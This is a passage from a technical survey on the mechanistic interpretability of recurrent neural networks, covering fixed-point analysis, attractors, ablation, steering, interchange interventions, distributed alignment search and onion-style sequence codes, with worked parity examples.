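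| Constant input | Steps needed to switch |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | never switches |
| 0.6 | 12 |
| 1.0 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 2 |
| 2.0 | 1 |

The twelve steps at 0.6 are due to a slow point near $h = -0.74$, where the state moves by only 0.034 per step because the two fixed points have just disappeared.

The weights therefore implement a one-bit memory, and we know which inputs switch it. The n-gram terms from the earlier section would not reveal this, because they come from an expansion around a hidden state of zero. The Jacobian there is 2, so a pulse of 0.1 followed by ten zeros gets a contribution of about 102, even though the true state can't exceed 1.

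### Line attractors in sentiment classifiers

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four kinds of recurrent network (plain, LSTM, GRU and a simpler gated type) on three sets of reviews. For each architecture they found about 500 approximate fixed points, where a unit's activation typically changed by less than 0.0001 per step. The points lay close to a curve, and the output weights pointed along it. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden states.

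In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the largest eigenvalue at these points corresponds to a memory of about 1,000 words, and the next two to about 100 words. By the end of an average Yelp review, which has about 175 words, about 84% of the first word's effect remains along the slowest direction, but only 17% along the other two.

The contribution of a word $x$ along the slowest direction is

$$r_1\,(\ell_1^\top J_{\text{inp}}\,x),$$

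where $J_{\text{inp}}$ says how a small input changes the hidden state. The number in brackets is how much of the word the network stores, and the vector $r_1$ is the direction in which it stores it. Averaged over 100 words of each kind, this number had opposite signs for positive and negative words and was near zero for neutral ones. The vector $r_1$ pointed along the line of fixed points. The network therefore keeps a running total of positive minus negative words, and the total stays put while it reads neutral text.

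A classifier that ignores word order can do the same. It reached 93.4% accuracy on Yelp, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM, and 88.5% on the IMDB reviews, where it beat all four recurrent architectures. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect that an unidentified mechanism, perhaps one that handles phrases like "not bad", gives the gated networks their lead on Yelp.

Their linear approximation could not have revealed such a mechanism. It uses the same Jacobian for every word, so the effect of "not good" is just the effect of "not" plus the effect of "good". Sun and Lu's expansion can represent negation because it gives each word its own matrix $A(x)$, but it does not show where the hidden state settles in the long run.

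The approximation's error was about 10% for a single step and accumulated over many steps. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues replaced the LSTM with its linearised version, classification got much worse, though a linear network trained from scratch was only about three percentage points worse than the LSTM. The line attractor is a good summary of how these networks store evidence, but it can't replace the networks. A plain network trained on Yelp was one exception to the common pattern, because its hidden state had an unstable oscillation.

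### Cycles and shared motifs

Looking only at a network's fixed points can give a misleading picture of what it has learned. When the two-unit parity network receives only 1s, it alternates between two states that encode the parity, and the fixed point is only the centre of that cycle.

*Recurrent networks recognize patterns with low-dimensional oscillations* (Murray, 2023) uses a task from the card game SET. A network sees three colours in turn, each green, purple or red, and must answer +1 if they are all the same or all different and −1 otherwise. The correct answer is +1 for nine of the 27 possible sequences. Murray found a cycle in the network's dynamics. He had expected a set of stable fixed points, with each colour moving the hidden state from one to another, as in a finite automaton.

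He trained a plain tanh network with 100 units, which answered all 27 sequences correctly. Its activity formed a loop when he plotted it in the two directions of greatest variation. Without any colours, the state went round the loop twice during the 50 steps of a trial. Purple moved the state forward by about 120 degrees, red moved it back by the same amount, and green had little effect, so the network is adding modulo 3. The three colours in a valid sequence are all the same or all different, so their shifts add up to −360, 0 or 360 degrees and the state always ends at the same place on the loop.

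Murray checked that the sequence purple, green, purple ended 120 degrees behind the valid position and red, green, red 120 degrees ahead, as the account predicts. He also wrote down a sine wave with these phase shifts, and it roughly reproduced the activity. This evidence comes from one network on a task with 27 cases, and the account treats green as having no effect although green visibly disturbs the loop. The answer also depends on when the output is read, because the output would move away from the correct value if the rotation continued after the trial.

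A network can also reuse cycles, fixed points and lines of fixed points across tasks. Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and David Sussillo call these reusable parts dynamical motifs. In their 2024 study (Murray summarises an earlier version), networks trained on many cognitive tasks used some of the same motifs for different tasks. Simple tasks used simple motifs, and complex tasks combined several. If this holds widely, explaining one motif helps to explain every task that uses it.

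Murray cautions that these networks were trained with penalties on large weights and large activity, which favour simple, low-dimensional dynamics. He used the same penalties himself to get a mechanism he could interpret. The simple dynamics may therefore come partly from the penalties, and a network trained only for accuracy might not have them.

### Networks driven by noise

*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which the fixed points reveal very little. A hidden Markov model moves at random among a few states and emits a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on its current state. The simplest model in the paper has two states and a 5% chance of switching at each step. One state emits symbol 1 with 99% probability, and the other emits symbol 3 with the same probability.

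The study trained 144 plain ReLU networks to imitate chains of two to five states, and six more to imitate either a fully connected three-state model or a four-state ring. It kept only the networks whose training converged. Each network received only random numbers as input and had to turn them into symbol sequences with the same statistics as those of the model it was imitating. The detailed analysis covers networks with 150 hidden units and 100 random inputs per step.

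With the input set to zero, every network that Torre and colleagues analysed settled at a single fixed point, rather than at a different one for each state of the Markov model. With random input, the hidden state followed a closed orbit, which was larger when the input was more variable. The orbit passes through slow regions, called clusters, where the network keeps favouring the same symbol, typically for more than eight steps. Random input eventually pushes the state into a "kick-zone" at the edge of the cluster, and from there it moves quickly to the next cluster almost regardless of the input.

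In the network imitating two states, two groups of three "kick units" start the moves between clusters. While the network is inside a cluster, the inputs to these units are well below the ReLU threshold. In the kick-zone, the inputs are close to the threshold, so a small random push can switch the units on. Two larger groups, with about 70 units, accumulate the noise that drives the kick units. When Torre and colleagues silenced the kick units, the network stayed in its cluster.

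We can't infer the number of states in the Markov model from the number of clusters. Networks trained on chains with more states did not develop more slow regions, because they produced the intermediate probabilities by changing how the output weights line up with the orbit. For the fully connected model, the networks developed three orbits, one for each pair of clusters.

The fixed point at zero input was not very informative because these networks never receive zero input in training or use. An input vector of 100 independent random numbers with variance 1 typically has a Euclidean length of about 10, which is far from zero. It was better here to measure how the state moves from many starting points under realistic input.

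It's less clear how closely the networks imitate the Markov models. In a two-state model, the chance of switching is 5% however long the current state has lasted. Torre and colleagues describe the networks' switching as quasi-periodic, which suggests that a switch becomes more likely as time passes. Three of their four measures (the frequencies of the symbols, the transitions between successive symbols, and how often the output changes) could match the Markov model's even if the networks stayed in each state for the wrong lengths of time. The fourth compares whole sequences, and its value was close to the one for two sets of sequences from the same Markov model.

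### Memories made of several variables

Fixed-point analysis is also less informative when many directions neither grow nor shrink. Suppose a network reads eight lists of eight numbers, each 1 or −1, and must then repeat them in order without further input. It must retain 64 numbers, so 64 eigenvalues should have a size close to 1. The number of such eigenvalues shows how much the network stores, but not where it stores each item.

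Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023), in *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, propose a change of coordinates for such tasks. They write the recurrent matrix as

$$V = \Xi\,\Phi\,\Xi^{\dagger},$$

where the columns of $\Xi$ are the directions that hold the stored variables, and $\Xi^{\dagger}$ reads the variables out of the hidden state. The matrix $\Phi$ says what happens to the variables at each step. In their proposed circuit, the content of variable 8 moves to variable 7, that of 7 moves to 6, and so on. Variable 8 receives a new value computed from the old ones, and the output layer reads it. For the repeating task, the new value is simply the old content of variable 1, so the eight items go round in a circle.

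The output weights give the direction of the last variable, and repeated multiplication by the recurrent matrix gives the directions of the others. In these coordinates, the shifting pattern was clear in the weights of networks trained on two of the tasks, although nothing was recognisable in the original weights.

Karuvally and colleagues then compared the eigenvalues of trained networks with those of the circuit, on four tasks with 20 random seeds per setting. Where the number of non-zero eigenvalues matched, the average error in their angles was between 0.0005 and 0.0112. In one setting, the network had 64 units for a task that needs exactly 64 dimensions. It reached 97% accuracy without matching the circuit, apparently by packing the variables into fewer dimensions.

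This comparison uses only the angles of the eigenvalues, which don't change with the choice of coordinates. Matching angles are therefore evidence that the network rotates its memory at the right rates, but they don't show which directions hold which variable. Identifying those directions depends on the basis $\Xi$, and Karuvally and colleagues report that the result can be sensitive to small errors in $\Xi$. In some cases, the eigenvalues matched the circuit but the new coordinates showed no clear pattern.

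An example with two stored variables shows how this can happen. Suppose their directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.02)$, and the hidden state is $(1, 0.02)$, so the variables are 0 and 1. If we estimate the second direction as $(1, 0.01)$, we read the variables as −1 and 2. Because the directions are almost parallel, an error of 0.01 in one entry changes both values by 1. Failing to find the pattern in these coordinates is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it. The method also assumes that the network behaves almost linearly, but Karuvally and colleagues found nonlinear storage when units were scarce or the penalty on large weights was high.

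### Could the search have missed something?

A numerical search finds only the points that its starting states lead to. Maheswaranathan and colleagues started from hidden states that their networks visit, because they wanted the fixed points that matter for the task. This can miss important ones. Suppose the one-bit memory receives only zeros and pulses of 3 or −3. Once it has settled at ±0.957, its state always stays at least 0.76 away from zero, because a pulse that flips the memory carries the state past zero in one step. But minimising $q$ leads to the unstable point at zero only from states between −0.44 and 0.44. A search from visited states would therefore find both memories but miss the unstable point that separates them.

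We can find the fixed points of a ReLU network exactly. Once we choose which units are on, the update is linear, so we can solve for its fixed point and then check whether the solution agrees with the choice. For the parity network with a constant input of 1, suppose both units are on. The equations are $r = r + s - 1$ and $s = 1 - r - s$, which give $r = -1$ and $s = 1$. A unit that is on can't be negative, so this isn't a fixed point of the network.

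An exhaustive search would try all $2^M$ choices for $M$ units, or about $2^{Mk}$ for a cycle of $k$ steps. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, avoid this with an algorithm called SCYFI. When a solution's signs don't match the choice that produced it, SCYFI uses those signs as its next choice. In the example, $r$ is negative and $s$ is positive, so SCYFI turns $r$ off and leaves $s$ on. This gives $(0, \tfrac12)$, which passes the check and is the true fixed point. After a success, or too many failures, the algorithm starts again from a random choice.

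Every fixed point or cycle that passes the check is real, and the check needs no threshold for how small $q$ must be. But SCYFI is only guaranteed to find all of them if it restarts enough times, and the user can't tell how many times is enough. To test SCYFI on larger networks, Eisenmann and colleagues built networks with one known fixed point and counted the steps it took to find it. In the cases they considered reasonable, the count grew polynomially or more slowly with the number of units. They could prove such scaling only under special conditions on the weights. The formula also fails when fixed points form a perfect line, as they do in the parity network while it receives 0s, because the equations then have infinitely many solutions.

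Some networks are small enough that a computer can find all their fixed points. Eisenmann and colleagues trained a network with six state variables and 20 ReLUs on voltage recordings from a rodent neuron. The ReLUs divide the state space into at most 60,460 regions, so a computer could solve the equations for a fixed point in every one. SCYFI also found a stable cycle of 39 steps in this network, which corresponds to the neuron's spikes. An exhaustive search for cycles of that length is impossible because there are about $10^{186}$ combinations of regions to check.

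A low-rank weight matrix can also make it practical to list every fixed point. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) proves that if the recurrent matrix has rank $R$, the number of systems of equations to solve grows only like $N^R$ for $N$ units. For 100 units and rank 2, that is on the order of 10,000 systems of two equations, compared with $2^{100}$ combinations of active and inactive units for ReLU networks in general. Even a complete list holds for only one constant input. A language network would need a separate list for each word, and these lists would still not show what happens when the words alternate.

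### Which states lead to which memory?

To predict how a network will respond, we also need to know which hidden states lead to which fixed point or cycle. In the one-bit memory, the boundary between states that lead to different fixed points is the unstable point at zero. In a network with more units, the boundary is usually a surface of all the states that lead to a saddle, which is a fixed point or cycle that attracts in some directions and repels in others.

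Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, compute a saddle's stable manifold, the surface of states that converge to the saddle, piece by piece. Near the saddle, the surface is flat and spanned by the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value. The algorithm samples points on this piece, runs the network backwards until they enter neighbouring linear regions, fits a new piece there and repeats.

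A network with 15 state variables and six ReLUs, trained to choose between two options, had two stable fixed points, one for each choice. They were 0.34 and 0.32 from the boundary, so the network is about equally resistant to disturbance in either state. In a network trained on recordings from a cortical neuron, the resting state was 1.2 from the boundary, and the spiking cycle never came closer than 2.3. These distances complete the candidate, as the threshold of 1.915 does for the one-bit memory.

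Running the network backwards requires that each hidden state have only one predecessor. Eisenmann and colleagues encourage this with a penalty during training, and argue that it suits networks that imitate physical systems. It is less suitable for networks that implement automata, because an automaton has to merge different histories into the same state. For example, on input 0, the parity network takes both $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ to $(1,0)$. In the worst case, the amount of computation also doubles with every additional ReLU, although trained networks tend to visit few of the possible regions. If the first search missed a saddle, its boundary will be missing too. In chaotic networks, where small differences keep growing as in Kolen's examples, the boundary can fold so finely that no list of flat or curved pieces describes it.

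### Attractors that no input reaches

Exact methods find attractors (stable fixed points, cycles and the like) whether or not the network ever visits them, so finding an attractor does not show that the network uses it. Suppose the one-bit memory starts at −0.957 and no input ever exceeds 0.5. With a constant input of 0.5, the lower stable point is at about −0.80. A larger state or input always gives a larger next state, so no sequence of these inputs can take the state above −0.80. The weights still embed the upper memory, but the network does not use it, since we could change the update for all positive states without affecting any output.

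Much of a trained network's weight matrix may be unnecessary for its task. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 units on each of two tasks. The first was to add up whichever of two noisy signals a cue selected, and the second was to produce sine waves of a given frequency. They looked for the directions in the weight matrix whose removal most changed the next hidden state, considering only states that the network visits during the task. Keeping 15 such directions was enough for the first task and 29 for the second, by the generous standard of at most four times the original error. When they instead chose directions by their size in the weight matrix, an example network for the first task needed 88.

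The same number of directions worked much less well when the effects were measured at random hidden states. Different weights matter at random states than along the network's usual paths, so a catalogue of all its attractors could consist largely of behaviour that the task never requires. That behaviour would still be relevant if the inputs changed. For example, a single input pulse of 2 is enough to make the one-bit memory use its upper state.

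## Does the network use the pattern?

An attractor in the weights, an extracted automaton or an accurate probe can reveal a pattern that the network contains but does not use. A probe can succeed through correlation alone. If "not" is more common in unfavourable reviews, a unit that tracks sentiment will help a probe guess whether a review contains "not", even if the network treats "not" like any other word. To find out what the outputs depend on, the experimenter has to change the hidden state and check whether the outputs change.

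Changing the hidden state gives stronger evidence that the network uses a pattern when the result matches a more specific prediction. With ablation, researchers remove part of the state and usually predict only that performance will suffer. With steering, they push the state in a chosen direction and predict which way the output will move. With an interchange intervention, they replace part of the state with its value from another input and predict the exact outputs.

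### Ablation

In the two-unit parity network, we can ablate $r$ by setting it to zero after every update. The output still alternates during a run of 1s, but falls to 0 whenever the input is 0. On 1, 0, 1, 1 the network outputs 1, 0, 1, 0 instead of 1, 1, 0, 1, so $r$ carries the parity past a 0. If we ablate $s$ instead, the output is always 0. The output therefore depends on $s$, but we can't determine from this result what role $s$ plays.

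Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, used ablation to study grammatical number. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb has to agree with "boys", although "car" is closer. Their LSTM had two layers of 650 units and was trained only to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. They counted an answer as correct if the LSTM gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. They then ablated the 1,300 units one at a time.

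Two units stood out. The table gives accuracy for sentences of the form above, and a dash means a drop of less than 10%.

| Subject and second noun | Intact LSTM | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, singular | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| Plural, plural | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| Singular, plural | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| Singular, singular | 99.2% | – | – |

Unit 776 matters for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. General damage to the network would not produce such a selective effect, so it is better evidence than a large drop in accuracy alone. The results also depended on the test sentences. On sentences from real text, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 had little effect.

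Even without a second noun, removing the matching unit lowered accuracy from about 99% to about 80% when a phrase like "openly and deliberately" came between subject and verb. But no single ablation did much harm in easier sentences, where the verb followed the subject directly or after only an adverb or a phrase like "most probably". The LSTM may still use number in these sentences, because other units also store it for a short time. In sentences with a second noun, a linear classifier could read the subject's number from the rest of the network for several words, until the second noun's number replaced it. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten units that behave this way. Removing all ten hurt performance on the easier sentences significantly more than removing ten random units, based on 1,000 random sets. Ablating units one at a time can therefore miss a pattern that the network stores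 in several places.

The weights also suggest how units 776 and 988 keep the second noun from changing the number they store. Another unit, 1150, stays active from the subject to the verb. Its connections to the two number units push their forget gates open and their input gates closed, and are between 7 and 16 standard deviations from the average. Removing unit 1150 alone did not bring accuracy down to chance, but removing it together with the other units that track sentence structure reduced accuracy on most of the hard sentences.

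### Steering

To steer a network, we add a multiple of some vector $v$ to the hidden state, or set the state's value along $v$. For example, in the sentiment classifiers with a line attractor, pushing the state one way along the line should make the network rate the review as more favourable.

Parity is harder to steer because steering works best for quantities that add up, and parity is a bit that flips. In the one-number recurrence, adding 1 to the state turns *even* (0) into *odd* (1). But if the state is already 1, adding 1 takes it to 2, which no input can produce, and further 1s in the input then make it alternate between −1 and 2.

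In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ablated and steered a recurrent network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network has three stacked convolutional LSTM layers and runs them three times before each move. Its hidden state has 96 channels, each with one number for every square of the grid.

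They inspected every channel and identified 59 that store planned moves, which they call path channels. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the player will push it right. They first tested this by ablation. At each step, they erased what a channel had stored and let the network recompute the channel from the latest observation and the other channels. Erasing all 59 path channels this way reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 random path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference is not just due to the number of channels.

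This shows that the path channels matter for planning, but not that labels such as "box right" are correct. So Taufeeque and colleagues also overwrote channels according to their labels to make the player choose a different action. The table shows how often this worked over 10,000 moves. The last two rows are for probes trained to predict the same movements.

| What they changed | Success |
|---|---|
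| Next-action channels, copied to all squares | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement and player-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Player-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe for player movement | 20.7% |

The next-action channels are close to the output, so their high scores are not surprising. The 86.3% for the box-movement channels is more informative because these channels hold the plan itself. The player-movement channels only matter when the player isn't pushing a box, but the test also included moves where the player was pushing one.

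Probes worked well for prediction. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reported a causal plan representation that predicts the player's actions about 50 steps ahead. But according to the 2025 paper, probes also put weight on channels that only correlate with the plan. Changing those channels does not redirect the player, which would explain why the probe for player movement scored so much lower than the channels.

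The same work also changed some of the network's weights. Certain weights extend a planned path one square at a time, so strengthening them should let the network hold longer plans. The network was trained on 10 by 10 boards. With these weights multiplied by 1.4, it solved a 40 by 40 level, though it needed a substitute output layer because the original accepts only the training size. In another test, the experimenters changed the negative values at walls, which normally make the network abandon a blocked path. When they made these values positive, the plan went through the wall, as predicted. Both demonstrations used selected levels, so they are weaker evidence than the scores over 10,000 moves.

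### An interchange on parity

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a *base* whose run we modify and a *source* that supplies the replacement. In the two-unit parity network, suppose the source is 1, 0, which has an odd number of 1s and leaves the state $(r, s)$ at $(1, 0)$. The base is 1, 1, which has an even number of 1s and leaves the state at $(0, 0)$. We put the source's state into the base run and then feed in 0, 1, 1. If the state carries the parity, every later output should flip.

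| | After 0 | After 1 | After 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base run without the swap | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction for the swap | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Actual output after the swap | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The prediction is correct at every step, but this test was too easy. The hidden state holds everything the network retains, so replacing all of it has the same effect as feeding in the source history followed by 0, 1, 1. We have only confirmed that the network gives the right answers on the string 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, which we could have checked without replacing the hidden state.

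The test becomes informative when we swap only part of the state. The padded network from the first section stores the parity without using it, so swapping $r$ and $s$ leaves every output unchanged.

We also have to choose the right part of the state to swap. Suppose we think that $r$ alone carries the parity, so we take $r = 1$ from the state $(1, 0)$ and put it into the state $(0, 1)$. Both states are *odd*, so the output should not change, but the new state is $(1, 1)$ and the output rises to 2. Of the nine ways to pair the network's three states as base and source, swapping $r$ gives the right outputs for only five. Swapping the sum $r + s$ and leaving the difference $r - s$ alone gives the right outputs for all nine, because this network represents parity along a direction that combines both units.

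### Grafting a state onto a new input

In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) studied a plain recurrent network with 12 hidden units. It had learned to predict the next character in sequences where the word ABCD appears among other letters, such as a long run of Es. After reading an E and then an A, the network predicted B. They then replaced its hidden state with the one they had identified for A, B or C, and gave it B, C or D, respectively, as the next input. The network now predicted C, D or E, as it would in the middle or at the end of the word.

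They describe the effect as reliable but give no success rate. Because they replaced the whole state, the result is close to what we would get by giving the network the corresponding letters. The result is informative mainly if the replacement state is an average over many occurrences of a letter, because it would then show that the average keeps the information the network needs for its next prediction.

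In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues trained two identical networks on the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN, then on the new word ABCDLMN. The networks had previously predicted E after ABCD, but now the next letter was L. In one network, whenever the input was D, the researchers inserted the state that normally follows J and K, so that the network predicted L. During training, this network predicted the new sequence more accurately than the other. Replacing only the input didn't help.

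Some of this advantage comes directly from the intervention, which supplies the right prediction after every D. It would have been useful to stop grafting at the end and then compare the two networks. Still, the network produced a different continuation when it received a different state, as we would expect if the state determines the position in the word.

### Learning which part to swap

In a network with 64 units, we can't guess the right direction as we did for $r + s$. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. The method applies an invertible matrix $R$ to the hidden state, swaps some of the new coordinates, and transforms the result back:

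$$h' = R^{-1}\big[D R\,h_{\text{source}} + (I - D) R\,h_{\text{base}}\big].$$

The matrix $D$ has ones on its diagonal for the coordinates to swap and zeros everywhere else. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts $R$ so that the outputs after a swap match the candidate's predictions as often as possible. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which they match. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that if this accuracy is perfect for every variable, all possible interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and in the network. In practice, researchers can test only a sample of the interventions.

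Because training searches for an $R$ that makes the candidate succeed, success on the training pairs is weak evidence. A rotation in 64 dimensions has 2,016 adjustable angles, enough to fit many accidental regularities. Accuracy must therefore be measured on new pairs of inputs. For a recurrent network, some of these should be longer than the training pairs, so that a rule fails if it only works for short histories.

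Two problems can remain even when the test uses new inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) discusses both. First, Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm can be aligned with a network if the transformation can be nonlinear and powerful enough. Second, Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that DAS can combine a direction that has no effect on the output with a *dormant* one, which affects the output but does not vary across real inputs. The swap then changes the behaviour as predicted, but through a route the network doesn't normally use.

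Control models help us interpret DAS results. If DAS also succeeds on an untrained network, its success on the trained one is only weak evidence that the trained network uses the pattern. Similarly, a failure is weak evidence against the pattern if DAS also fails on a network that we know has the pattern in the assumed form.

A perfect score also doesn't prove that the network stores the variable being tested, because several algorithms can pass the same causal test. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, found a perfect alignment for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". But the aligned part of the state broke down into pieces that encode the identities of the two words. Swapping both identities also swaps the relation, so the first test could not distinguish a network that stores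 the relation from one that stores only the words.

### Sequences stored like an onion

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, by Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), shows how much a test's result can depend on the form in which we expect a network to store information. They trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them in order, with each output fed back as the next input. They trained five networks of each size, from 48 to 1,024 hidden units. The smallest networks repeated 95% of test sequences without error, those with 64 units 97%, and the larger ones nearly all.

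To repeat a sequence, a network must retain which symbol was at each position. The first hypothesis was that each position has its own subspace, a set of directions in the hidden state that holds only that position's symbol. The test used a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) that learns both a rotation of the hidden state and which of the rotated coordinates belong to each position. Suppose the base sequence is X, d, Y, c and the source sequence is b, 4, a, 1. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the subspaces for positions one and three in the base's hidden state with those from the source's should make the network output b, d, a, c. A trial counted as a success only if the whole output was correct.

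The test of the first hypothesis failed completely for the small networks. The second hypothesis was that the networks store pairs of neighbouring symbols. This would help a network repeat a sequence, because it could look up the symbol it had just produced and find the next one. The pair test worked for networks with 256 units and partly for those with 128, but it also failed for the smallest networks.

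| Accuracy of the intervention | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| "Onion" code | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The idea for the third hypothesis came from the gates that admit new input to the hidden state. In a network with 1,024 units, different units closed their gates sharply at different positions, so each position had its own units. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed together and gradually, so each new symbol entered the same units at a smaller scale than the one before.

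Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, and they built a toy model to explain it. Each symbol has a vector, and each position multiplies it by 0.4 once more than the last. If A is $(1, 0)$ and B is $(0, 1)$, the sequence A, B, A becomes

$$(1, 0) + 0.4\,(0, 1) + 0.16\,(1, 0) = (1.16,\ 0.4).$$

The largest entry belongs to A, so the model outputs A and subtracts $(1, 0)$. This leaves $(0.16, 0.4)$, where B's entry is largest. After the model outputs B and subtracts $(0, 0.4)$, only the last A remains. With a factor below 0.5, the contributions of all later symbols add up to less than that of the current symbol, so the current symbol always has the largest entry.

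No subspace here encodes only the second position. Changing the second symbol from B to A moves the state to $(1.56, 0)$, along the same directions that encode the first and third symbols. Swapping the state's component along any direction therefore affects several positions at once.

To test this code in the GRUs, they replaced one symbol by adding a scaled difference of two vectors:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b.$$

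The scale $s_j$ depends on the position $j$, mainly through the exponential term. Training found the symbol vectors $e$ and the scaling parameters $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ without changing the GRU. The intervention worked 83% of the time with 48 units and 87% with 64. When $\gamma$ and $\beta$ were fixed at 1, which removes the exponential decay, accuracy was 21%. For 64 units this test has 2,176 adjustable numbers, about as many as a rotation, so extra flexibility does not explain its success.

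To check whether DAS works on small networks, they trained control GRUs that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence. A network with an onion code needs this feedback to determine which layer to remove next. In the control networks with 64 units, the pair test reached 95% and the onion test only 41%, so DAS can find a linear code in a network of that size. The control is less helpful for 48 units, because the network without feedback did not learn the task well and none of the three tests worked.

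Like the subspace swaps, ordinary probes did poorly. A linear probe recovered the whole sequence from the 64-unit GRU's final state only 1% of the time, and a nonlinear probe 4%, although the GRU repeats 97% of sequences correctly. A probe that removes one layer at a time recovered the sequence 97% of the time. The tests that failed, which were the ordinary probes and the first two interventions, rejected the assumption that the network stores the symbols in separate subspaces. If we had relied on those tests alone, we might have concluded that it doesn't store the symbols at all.

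Passing the onion test is not enough to show that a network uses an onion code, because the test also works 94–95% of the time in the two largest sizes, where separate subspaces explain the behaviour as well or better. Csordás and colleagues suspect that a flexible set of scales can imitate the large networks because they also close their gates in order. The evidence for an onion code is strong in the smallest networks because the linear tests failed there and the control worked, at least for 64 units. Even in those networks, 13–17% of the interventions fail, and it isn't known whether the network or the fitted formula is responsible.

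### States that no input produces

When we put $r = 1$ into the parity state $(0, 1)$, the network ended up in $(1, 1)$, which no input can produce. Its output of 2 reveals the problem, but the output doesn't always do so. Suppose the output layer also subtracts $\text{ReLU}(r + s - 1)$. On real inputs $r + s$ is never above 1, so this term is always zero and doesn't change the network's behavior. After the swap, the term is 1 and lowers the output from 2 to 1, the value we would expect if $r$ alone carried the parity. The candidate is wrong, and it passes only because of a term that real inputs never activate. The error appears at the next 1 in the input, when the network outputs 1 instead of 0, which is a good reason to compare all later outputs and not only the first.

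Grant and colleagues prove that swapping individual units will produce unnatural states for nearly any shape that the natural states form. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around zero, taking the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in real networks for three common methods, including a version of DAS. All three produced states that differed from natural states more than natural states differ from each other, even though the methods had high accuracy.

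An unnatural state can be harmless. When we swapped $r + s$ between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, the new state was $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, which no input produces either. But both the update and the output depend only on $r + s$, so the network behaves exactly as it would in a natural *odd* state. Grant and colleagues call a change harmless if it lies in the behavioural null-space, the set of changes that don't affect the network's behaviour. Harmful changes activate hidden pathways, like the extra term above, or alter behaviour that the test doesn't measure.

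One check is to measure how far each altered state is from the natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score text, fits a Gaussian distribution to natural activations and computes the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a - \mu)},$$

where $a$ is the altered activation, $\mu$ the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance. It flags anything above 2. If the intervention also changes the result by at least a tenth of the original difference, the library classifies the deviation as potentially harmful.

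This would need adjusting for the hidden state of a recurrent network. With 100 units, a typical state drawn from the Gaussian has a distance of about 10, so a threshold of 2 would flag almost everything. A Gaussian also can't detect gaps between groups of states. In the one-number parity recurrence, the natural states are 0 and 1. If they are equally common, the mean is 0.5, so an altered state of 0.5 gets a distance of zero even though no input produces it. Measuring the distance to the nearest state the network actually visits would catch this case.

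Another approach is to avoid unnatural states. Grant and colleagues add a penalty while training the alignment, so that the altered states stay closer to natural ones. In a language model with seven billion parameters, the penalty reduced the deviation without making the interventions less accurate. The Sokoban ablation was designed for a similar purpose. It let the network recompute each channel after erasing its memory, which kept the values closer to those the network encountered in training.

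## Did training put the pattern there?

Interventions can show that a network uses a pattern, but not that training created it. A network starts with random weights, which already make it respond differently to different histories. The obvious control is to run the same analysis on the network before training. If the pattern is already present, training didn't create it. This control needs only a copy of the initial weights, but many studies omit it.

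### What random weights already do

Training usually starts from small random weights. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that such a network sorts its histories before it has learned anything. If the weights are small enough, the update for each symbol is a contraction. This means that there is a number $\rho$ below 1 such that, for any two hidden states $h$ and $h'$,

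$$\lVert f(h, x) - f(h', x)\rVert \leq \rho\,\lVert h - h'\rVert.$$

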